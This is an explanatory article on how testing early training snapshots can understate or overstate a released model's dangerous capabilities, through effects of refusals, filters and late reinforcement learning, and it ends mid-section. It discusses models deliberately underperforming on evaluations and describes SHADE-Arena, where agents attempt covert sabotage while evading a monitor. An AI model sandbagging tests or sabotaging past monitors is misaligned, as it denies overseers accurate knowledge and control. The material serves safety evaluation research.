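# Whether earlier training snapshots understate or overstate a shipped model's dangerous capabilities

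## What does it mean for an earlier snapshot to understate or overstate the shipped model?

Companies that build large language models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The results help a company decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to add. But testing takes time, and training often continues during it. Many results therefore come from a snapshot (also called a checkpoint), a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The shipped model, which is the version users receive, may have different weights from the snapshot.

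Weeks can pass between the testing of a snapshot and the model's release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, dates its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, and in a later report it calls the snapshot it examined "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model on November 9, nearly seven weeks later, so METR's tests could not reflect any changes Anthropic made in between.

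An earlier snapshot understates the shipped model's dangerous capabilities if its result is lower than the shipped model's, and overstates them if its result is higher. Whether it understates or overstates them can depend on which snapshot the testers used and what they meant by "result".

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. It gains much of its knowledge at this stage, including whatever it knows about viruses or software flaws. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers follow with instruction tuning, further training on examples of requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts answers or tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely.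 Safety training uses much the same methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests or limit its help with them. Finally, the developer picks a release candidate, the version it will ship unless the last tests reveal a problem.

Companies describe these training stages only in outline. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company combined supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) with reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". The stages also overlap, and safety training need not be a separate last step. OpenAI trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their written reasoning, and it also uses that reasoning for safety by having the models think through its safety policies when a request looks risky.

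Developers can save a snapshot at any point during training. One from the middle of reinforcement learning has completed pretraining but has had only some of the practice at coding and using tools, and perhaps little safety training. One from near the end may differ from the shipped model only by minor refinements, as with the two o1 checkpoints that OpenAI names under *Scope of testing* in its published safety documentation.

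### Early against late, and without against with

Testers who want to know what a model could do for a determined criminal often use a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to help with any request. Often this version can't be a snapshot from just before safety training, because training had no such point. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for several goals at once, including refusal, and must then build a helpful-only version deliberately. That version branches off at some point from the shipped model's training and receives separate training of its own.

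OpenAI's labels for versions tested before and after safety measures, "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation", add to the confusion because they sound like points in time. Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model by its behaviour, as one that refuses nothing. Anthropic, which tests several snapshots of each model, separates the kinds more clearly. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the document of test results published with the models, lists safety-trained snapshots, helpful-only snapshots and final release candidates. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled test transcripts from two partially trained snapshots, as well as from the final snapshot and a helpful-only one, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The passage lists the helpful-only snapshot separately and doesn't say where it falls in the sequence.

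Comparing an early snapshot with a later one shows what further training did to the model, while comparing a snapshot without safety training to one with it shows what safety training did. Published scores can mix the two comparisons, as some do in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explains that several kinds of biology test were prone to "refusal-based underperformance": sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous help, uplift trials (experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without the model), and automated tests concerning known weapons. Several of the scores on these tests therefore come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. (Anthropic contradicts this in another passage, which states that every evaluation in that part of the card used the final snapshot.) Such a snapshot has had less training than the shipped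 model and refuses less. If the later training added ability, the first difference lowers the snapshot's score relative to the shipped model's, and the second raises it.

### Three meanings of "capability"

A model's underlying capability is what it can do when it tries and when testers have prompted and equipped it well. Nobody observes this directly. Tests produce a measured score, which can differ from the underlying capability because of refusals, poor prompting or luck. What a user gets from the finished product differs from both, because companies add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them.

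The effect of filters is unusually easy to see in Anthropic's recent releases, because the company ships the same weights under two names. Fable goes to the general public with strong biology and cybersecurity filters, and Mythos goes to vetted organisations with looser ones. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the 5.1 release, cites a footnote in Anthropic's results showing that cyber filters lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. According to the same post, a filter on the earlier Fable 5 sent the hardest tasks to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users complained that Fable had become dumber, though its weights were the same.

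A new model can be more capable than its predecessor without giving users access to more capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cyber tests when neither had safeguards, but that the two were about level with safeguards in place.

A model can still refuse requests after its filters are switched off, because training has built refusals into its weights. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities, but it used a helpful-only snapshot for those biology scores because of refusals. On a test like that, the unfiltered model's score is a poor guide to what it could do.

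Each meaning has its own gap, and in each case the gap is the shipped model's figure minus the snapshot's, so that a positive gap means the snapshot understated:

- The capability gap compares what the two versions can do when they try.
- The score gap compares what they score on the same test under the same conditions.
- The access gap compares what a user can get out of the finished product with what the snapshot scored. The conditions are not the same here, since the snapshot had no product filters around it, but this is the gap to look at when asking whether an early test was too gloomy about the product.

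### A simple model of the score

A short formula ties capability and score together:

S = A(1 − r)

S is the measured score, A is the share of tasks the model completes when it tries, and r is the share it refuses. A refusal counts as a failure.

In an invented example, a helpful-only early snapshot succeeds on 40% of tasks and refuses none, so A = 0.40, r = 0 and S = 0.40. By release, further training has raised A to 0.50, but the shipped model refuses 30% of the tasks, so it scores 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. The snapshot therefore overstates the shipped model's score by 5 percentage points (a score gap of −0.05) and understates its capability by 10 percentage points (a capability gap of +0.10).

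The change in score splits into the two comparisons from before. Later training added 10 points, and refusals removed 15 (0.50 × 0.30). The two effects would have cancelled out at a refusal rate of 20%, since 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. At a lower refusal rate, the snapshot would have understated the score as well.

Suppose that the developer had also saved a safety-trained version of the early snapshot and a helpful-only version of the final model, and that both safety-trained versions refuse 30% of tasks.

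| | Helpful-only (r = 0) | Safety-trained (r = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot (A = 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| End of training (A = 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The shipped model, at the bottom right, scores 0.35. A tester who used the early safety-trained version would have measured 0.28 and understated the shipped model's score by 7 points. A tester who used the early helpful-only version, from the same point in the same training run, would have measured 0.40 and overstated it by 5 points. Each column compares early and late versions, and each row compares versions without and with safety training. Both factors change along the diagonal from 0.40 to 0.35, so that comparison isolates the effect of neither.

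Filters lower the user's success rate further. If they block four in five of the answers the shipped model would otherwise give, regardless of quality, a user succeeds on 7% of tasks and the access gap is −0.33.

The formula assumes that the refused tasks are as hard, on average, as the rest, but nothing guarantees this. A model might refuse the most blatant requests, which could be simple factual questions it would have answered correctly or requests for a complete weapon design that it would have gotten wrong. A tester who sees a score of 0.35 and a refusal rate of 0.30 knows only that the true A lies between 0.35 (if the model would have failed every refused task) and 0.65 (if it would have solved them all). The early snapshot's 0.40 falls inside that range, so it understates the shipped model's capability only if the shipped model would have solved more than one in six of the tasks it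 refused. Testers cannot determine this from the shipped model's score and refusal rate alone, which is a good reason to build a helpful-only version of the final model.

A helpful-only version does not always have r = 0. Anthropic found that its helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though it did not think this changed its conclusions. Also, A equals underlying capability only if the testers brought out the model's best work. With poor prompts or missing tools, A is too low even when the model refuses nothing.

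Researchers can sometimes measure A and r separately. Bowen and colleagues estimated the chemistry knowledge of four models from 2024 with multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o did about equally well on the multiple-choice test, at 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with around half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A test of only the open requests would have shown a large gap between the two models, mostly because of refusals. The design is sound, though 39 requests is a small sample and the two formats may not demand quite the same skill.

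### Why the sign matters

Many dangerous-capability tests are rule-out tests, in which a low enough score counts as showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes its rule-out evaluations as "early proxies" of the thresholds the company worries about. They are easier than the dangerous tasks themselves, so a model that fails them presumably cannot do those tasks either. A high score means that the test can no longer rule danger out, not that the model is dangerous. For example, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one, so METR had to rely on other evidence.

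Testing an earlier snapshot can be wrong in two directions, with very different consequences. If the snapshot overstates the shipped model's capability, the developer may add safeguards the model did not need. Anthropic accepted that risk with Claude Opus 4, which it released under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out the need for them. If the snapshot understates the capability, a dangerous model may pass the test.

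If the rule-out line in the invented example is 0.45, the early snapshot passes with a score of 0.40. But the shipped model is capable of 0.50, so it should not have passed. Retesting the shipped model would not have caught the mistake, because it scores only 0.35. A developer who compared the two scores might even conclude that the early test had overstated the shipped model's capabilities.

A conservative test is one whose result is at least as alarming as the shipped model's true capability warrants. In the formula's terms, the tested version's S must be no lower than the shipped model's A, and exceeding the shipped model's S is not enough. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a developer's policy for checks before release, instead applies the word to the test's cutoffs, which it sets "conservatively to err on the side of safety". A low enough cutoff does help. At 0.35, the early snapshot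 would have failed the test. But the margin has to be at least as large as the capability gap, and margins shrink as models improve. By Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model had roughly reached the scores the company had set in advance for ruling out its next threshold for autonomous research.

All of this treats underlying capability as the standard, which is right only if someone can access that capability. Bowen and colleagues list jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), fine-tuning services that let customers retrain a model, and theft of the weights as ways to do so. Where a company publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away. When the researchers trained Llama 3 models, whose weights Meta has published, to be helpful-only, refusals fell sharply and accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions held up. They conclude that testing a model with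 its safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do, because nobody can try every future jailbreak.

A developer can argue for release on the grounds that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards will hold. The first argument depends on A, and refusals interfere with measuring it. The second depends on r and the filters, while A shows how bad a failure would be. Anthropic reported evidence of both kinds for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run the operation by itself, and the fully trained model refused.

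In the invented example, the snapshot's 0.40 is far too high for an ordinary user whom the filters stop, and too low for a thief who has the weights. Real safeguards can stop most users without stopping everyone. Anthropic judged in mid-2026 that breaking the cyber safeguards on its Mythos 5 generation of models was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The tests are about the few users who get past the safeguards, for whom the relevant figure is 0.50, rather than the 0.07 that applies to most users.

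## Does late training usually make a model more capable?

Late training usually raises scores on the skills it rewards, such as mathematics, coding and tool use. It improves factual recall less, and it can lower scores on skills it doesn't reward. The most detailed evidence comes from tests of ordinary skills on open models, many of them small. It therefore indicates the direction of the effect on dangerous capabilities more reliably than the size.

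### How rewards raise a success rate

Late reinforcement learning is easiest to follow on tasks that a program can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a pretrained model to produce an experimental model called R1-Zero. At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 separate attempts at each. A program rewarded an attempt for reaching the right answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The training algorithm then worked out how each attempt compared with the whole group of attempts at the same question:

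advantage = (the attempt's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, with a penalty for differing too much from a reference copy of the model. Then it moves on to new questions.

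The model can learn only from its own attempts that happen to work, because it is never shown a solution. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, they earn the same reward, so the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one over another. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries gets at least one success in a group of 16 only about 15% of the time.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt and the score jumped, so testing a snapshot from step 8,000 would have missed the gain.

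Some of the gain from this kind of training has little to do with solving problems. A grading program looks for the answer in a particular place and marks a model wrong if the model rambles until it hits the length limit. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that the small pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its attempts at a set of mathematics problems. Two versions that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning failed to finish only 2–3%, and their single-attempt success rates were 26 and 42 points higher. Finishing more often must account for part of the difference. Learning to follow instructions helps in the same way, because a model that writes working code but saves it in the wrong file can still fail the test.

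Training a model to finish its answers and format them properly can raise its measured score without adding knowledge. The underlying capability may barely change, since a tester could have got such answers from the earlier snapshot with good prompts and a few worked examples.

Tool use falls in between. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 runs of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) from before reinforcement learning with 100 from after. The share of its tool calls that went to a general-purpose command line fell from 22.6% to 13.9%, as the agent learned to pick the right specialised tool. It also got better at checking its work and at solving a task after a command had failed, though recovering from errors remained its weakest skill. A better prompt can list the available tools, but it is less likely to make the model recover well from a mistake 30 steps into a task.

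### Scores from successive stages

In March 2024, METR measured how much OpenAI's training after the pretraining stage had improved GPT-4 as an agent. It tested the pretrained model, the first released version and the June 2023 update on 195 tasks, including small programming jobs, repairs to broken servers, web research and two easy hacking exercises. All three used the same simple program for running commands. The pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 version on 30% (±6), a gain of 26 points before rounding. That was about as much as METR gained by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then tried to improve the June version with better tools and prompts, and with a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

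The 26-point gain that METR measured is probably much larger than the typical gap between a snapshot and a shipped model. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, which performed poorly, and it had chosen tasks partly because its current agents could do some of them. If a company tests a snapshot halfway through reinforcement learning, that snapshot probably already has most of the gain, and the remaining gap comes from more of the same training.

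The clearest public example of that difference comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models' data and intermediate snapshots. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to step 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The older release is therefore an early snapshot of the newer one, and both have scores on the same tests. The table also shows two earlier stages, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

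| Test (scores in %) | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | RL, step 750 | RL, step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
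| PopQA (short factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Between steps 750 and 2,300, the model gained more than 5 points in mathematics and 20 in following instructions. Programming stayed flat, while factual recall fell by a point and chat quality by 5. The institute stopped at step 2,300 because it ran out of computing power, and scores had not levelled off. A dangerous-capability test at step 750 would have understated the later model's capabilities if the test depended on reasoning or on following complicated instructions, and might have overstated them slightly if it depended on recall.

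DeepSeek published scores for the stages of R1, the model it built for general use after R1-Zero. The company alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and named the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the second round of fine-tuning started from the pretrained model, so Dev3 is not a further-trained Dev2. The two fair comparisons are Dev1 with Dev2 and Dev3 with R1, which show the model before and after a stretch of reinforcement learning.

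| Test | Dev1 | Dev2 (Dev1 after RL) | Dev3 | R1 (Dev3 after RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software, %) | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
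| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (%) | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Every score rose in the first stretch. In the second, mathematics and science scores had little room left to rise, while programming scores kept improving. The largest gain from a stage without reinforcement learning was on Aider-Polyglot, where the score rose from 25.6% for Dev2 to 44.8% for Dev3. Guo and colleagues attribute this gain to the data added in the second round of fine-tuning, including code-engineering data. So a developer can change a score substantially by adding new training data late, even without reinforcement learning.

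### Long cyber tasks and biology questions

Late training should matter most for long tasks, where one mistake can make the whole attempt fail. If breaking into a network takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot undo mistakes will succeed 36% of the time (0.95^20). If further training raises its reliability to 98% per step, its success rate nearly doubles, to 67%. The gain would be larger if training also taught the model to repair mistakes. An early snapshot could therefore look almost as good as the shipped model on short exercises and still be much less likely to complete a full attack.

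Published experiments on security tasks fit this, although they are small. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks weak encryption to recover a hidden string. Its success rate during training rose gradually from 10% to 30% over the whole run, so a snapshot from the middle would have understated the final model's ability.

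The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a specialised security model of the same size before and after reinforcement learning. The model gained about 6 points on each of two tests that call for extended analysis of vulnerabilities. Its security knowledge did not improve overall, as it lost 2.4 points on one test and gained 0.5 on another. None of these tests comes close to requiring an unaided attack on a real network.

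Answering a factual question about a virus takes one step, and a model usually can't reason its way to a fact that wasn't in its pretraining data. This suggests that earlier snapshots and the shipped model would differ little on biology tests made up of such questions. Olmo 3's PopQA scores fell during reinforcement learning, which supports this. DeepSeek-R1's SimpleQA scores rose by 10 points in one stretch of reinforcement learning and 5 in the other, most likely because reinforcement learning restored access to some facts that fine-tuning had made harder to retrieve. R1-Zero, trained from the same pretrained model, had already scored 30.3%, almost exactly R1's final score.

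Other work supports the idea that a model can hold facts it fails to produce. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model was rewarded for answering questions about rare facts, it could answer questions about common facts that it had previously failed to retrieve. The training questions covered different kinds of relation from the test questions, so the model cannot have learned the answers during this training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning also helps a model retrieve knowledge it already holds when it is trained to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning first.

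Scores on factual biology questions could therefore rise late in training, but what the model learned earlier limits how far, and a developer that rewards only mathematics and code has less reason to expect a rise. Planning an experiment or working out why one failed takes several steps of reasoning, so scores on biology tests of those skills probably change more like scores on the cyber tasks.

### New ability or better odds?

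Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a model. It may add abilities, or it may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. It equals the ordinary success rate when k is 1, and when k is large it shows whether the model can solve the problem at all. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

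Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Across successive snapshots from a single training run, the success rate on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

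A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both can happen at once. Before training, a model solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 6% to 30%, while its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the untrained model's score on mathematics problems, so Yue and colleagues read through the successful attempts at the hardest problems in one set. The untrained model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of reasoning. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the training had only selected among solutions the model could already produce. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning extended the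 range of problems it could solve.

One reply is that such experiments stop training too soon. That was the argument for ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for thousands of steps. But *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's gains in mathematics flattened at around 3,000 steps and then reversed. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 restarted progress. This is plausible because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but about a 40% chance in 512. A plateau in a developer's scores may therefore reflect the training settings, and changing them after the test could make the scores rise again.

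Another reply is that tests on mathematics can miss capabilities that late training adds. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a small library. Some questions needed two searches, with the second depending on what the first had found. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77. The trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three.

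The result points in the opposite direction from Yue's, but only six questions changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The mathematics problems also show that a few questions switch between solved and unsolved anyway.

*KARL* (2026) describes a larger effect in another search agent. After three rounds of training, the agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. Its developers take this as evidence of new ability, but sixteen attempts are too few to settle that, because the untrained models in Yue's experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

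Yang tested whether the reported crossovers were real. He compared each pair of models on the same problems and accepted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine published models tested at the usual length limits, one narrowly passed, and it failed once he corrected for the number of tests. The length limit could itself create or hide a crossover, because untrained models write longer answers and more of them get cut off. One model's curves did not cross at a limit of 8,000 tokens (word fragments), crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with support at 32,000.

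The effect may still be present, because Yang calculates that his test of ProRL at 16,000 tokens had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the estimated size. On 1,060 fresh competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, he confirmed crossovers for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them ProRL's. They led by 8 and 11 points with a single attempt and trailed by about 2 points with 128 attempts. He did not confirm a loss for either of two models with 7 billion parameters.

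The losses came from a small minority of problems. Yang describes two competition problems, each of which an untrained model had solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On about 2–3% of the problems that the untrained model could solve, the trained model failed in this way, repeatedly giving the same wrong answer. It usually still failed even with a correct start to the solution.

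In mathematics, the evidence suggests that late training raises a model's chance of solving most problems, with a small but real loss on a few. It could plausibly give agents new abilities, but there is still little evidence that it does.

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model succeed more often at tasks it can already sometimes do, an early snapshot has most of the shipped model's abilities, and testers can find them by allowing many attempts. A test with one attempt would understate the shipped model's capabilities, but a test with 100 might match or even overstate them. If training adds new abilities, extra attempts won't reveal them, and the snapshot will understate what the shipped model can do. Most of these experiments start from a model with no reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence about the whole of this training than about its last few weeks.

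A higher success rate can be dangerous even if the model gains no new abilities. Someone breaking into a computer can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, and can run the model hundreds of times. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% saves them money and makes them less likely to be noticed. Someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks and scarce materials to find out that the advice was wrong. They can't test 256 answers to find the right one, so a model that is right more often on the first attempt gives them something close to a new ability.

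### When the later version scores lower

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a preview outscoring the released model. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests of abstract reasoning, tested a preview of o3 on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Even the preview's lower score overstated the released model's medium-setting score by about 23 points.

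The released o3's lower score may partly reflect less computing power and different training data, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole drop to later training making the model worse at reasoning. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, but it also said that users could not get as much computing power as the preview had used. More computing power alone, with no change to the weights, had raised the preview's score by 12 points. The preview had also trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI did not train the released model on it directly. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat and other products.

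Missing answers explain only a little of the drop. At medium effort, the released model returned 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. It tended to answer the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. Nobody has published a test of both versions with equal computing power, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the weights.

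Computing power is less likely to explain why DeepSeek's finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8% against 88.1%). R1-Zero was a separate experiment, not an early snapshot of R1, but the comparison suggests that making a model pleasant to use can make it somewhat less capable. DeepSeek saw this directly when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language. Performance fell slightly, but the company kept the reward because people found the result easier to read.

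Google's May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on coding but seems to have become worse at other tasks, and the June preview seems to have done the opposite. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)* gives the June version 146 on an index that combines more than 42 tests, while Epoch AI gives the May version 141. But the June version ranked below the May one on LiveBench, another collection of tests. A tester who had only the May preview would have understated the June version's capabilities on Epoch AI's index and overstated them on LiveBench.

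## How far do refusals and deliberate underperformance lower a later snapshot's scores?

Safety training can make a later snapshot score much lower than an earlier one while leaving its abilities almost unchanged, because the later snapshot may refuse, give only part of an answer, or recognise a test and deliberately underperform. On openly dangerous requests, refusals can reduce the score to nearly zero. Safety training can also damage a model's reasoning, in which case the lower score is accurate. In published experiments, this damage lowered scores by anywhere from nothing to about 30 points, depending on the training method. There is much less evidence that models deliberately lower their own capability scores, and Anthropic found no clear case when it checked Claude Opus 4.8.

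### Refusals depend on how the question looks

A model that refuses almost every open-ended request about chemical weapons may answer hundreds of multiple-choice questions on the same chemistry without refusing any. Bowen and colleagues took their multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of questions that are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Each answer is a single letter, so it doesn't give anyone a procedure to follow. The open-ended versions looked like requests a would-be poisoner might type, which models learn to decline during safety training.

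Refusals can hide large differences in knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 all complied with 10–15% of the unsafe requests, but o1 got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. At a compliance rate of 12.5%, the formula S = A(1 − r) gives o1 a score of about 9% on the open requests and Gemini about 6%. With 39 requests, the difference is roughly one correct answer.

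The formula did not hold up when the researchers graded open answers directly. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they retrained to be helpful-only, refused 80% of the 39 requests before retraining and 8% after, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. Because it attempted more than four times as many requests, its share of correct answers should have risen about as much, but it fell from 18% to 15%. Bowen and colleagues put little trust in these open-ended scores, because the automatic grader sometimes credited a model with more correct answers than its refusal rate allowed. The case that refusals hide dangerous knowledge therefore rests on separate measurements of knowledge and willingness, not on a direct count of dangerous answers before and after retraining.

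Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two measurements on a larger scale. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing the models' refusals. They measured accuracy on nearly 4,000 WMDP questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They counted whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable as its answer, so even a model inclined to refuse gave one. They measured compliance on 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, then multiplied accuracy by compliance, which amounts to A(1 − r).

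On biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from typically less than 5% of requests to as much as 95%. If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, a model with 85% accuracy would score 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%.

With refusals intact, the combined score stayed below 0.05 for most models and barely changed with size. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception because it complied more often. Without refusals, the score rose with model size. A tester who had only the safety-trained versions would have missed most of the difference between the smallest and largest models.

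Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the product of accuracy and compliance is only a proxy. The accuracy figure comes from harmless questions and the compliance figure from dangerous ones, so the product overstates the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately. Guessing also raises the score. A model that knew nothing but always complied would guess a quarter of the multiple-choice questions correctly and score 0.25.

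They also found that removing refusals can weaken a model. One of their two techniques lowered the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, while multiple-choice accuracy held up. The other technique did not cause this drop. A helpful-only version can therefore perform worse than the model it is meant to represent, and a multiple-choice test may not detect the difference.

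Refusals lower a test score more when the questions are closer to weapon-building than to textbook material. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 0.36% of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects and responded harmlessly to 98% of requests that broke its rules. Refusals would barely lower such a model's score on a test that resembled the acceptable requests, but would remove almost all of its score on a test that resembled the rule-breaking ones.

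Refusals can also lower agents' scores. SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, gives an agent an ordinary job and a harmful side task, and tells it to do both without raising a monitor's suspicion. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 attempted the side task in about 33% of runs, against about 90% for the older Opus 4.6. The newer model's low attempt rate is a poor measure of its skill. Without extended reasoning, it completed the side task in 15% of runs, but this rose to 41% after Anthropic fine-tuned it on successful runs of a different test.

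### One model with and without filters

Product filters can reverse which of two models scores higher. In May 2026, Anthropic ran several cyber tests on Opus 4.8 and its predecessor Opus 4.7, with and without the cyber filters.

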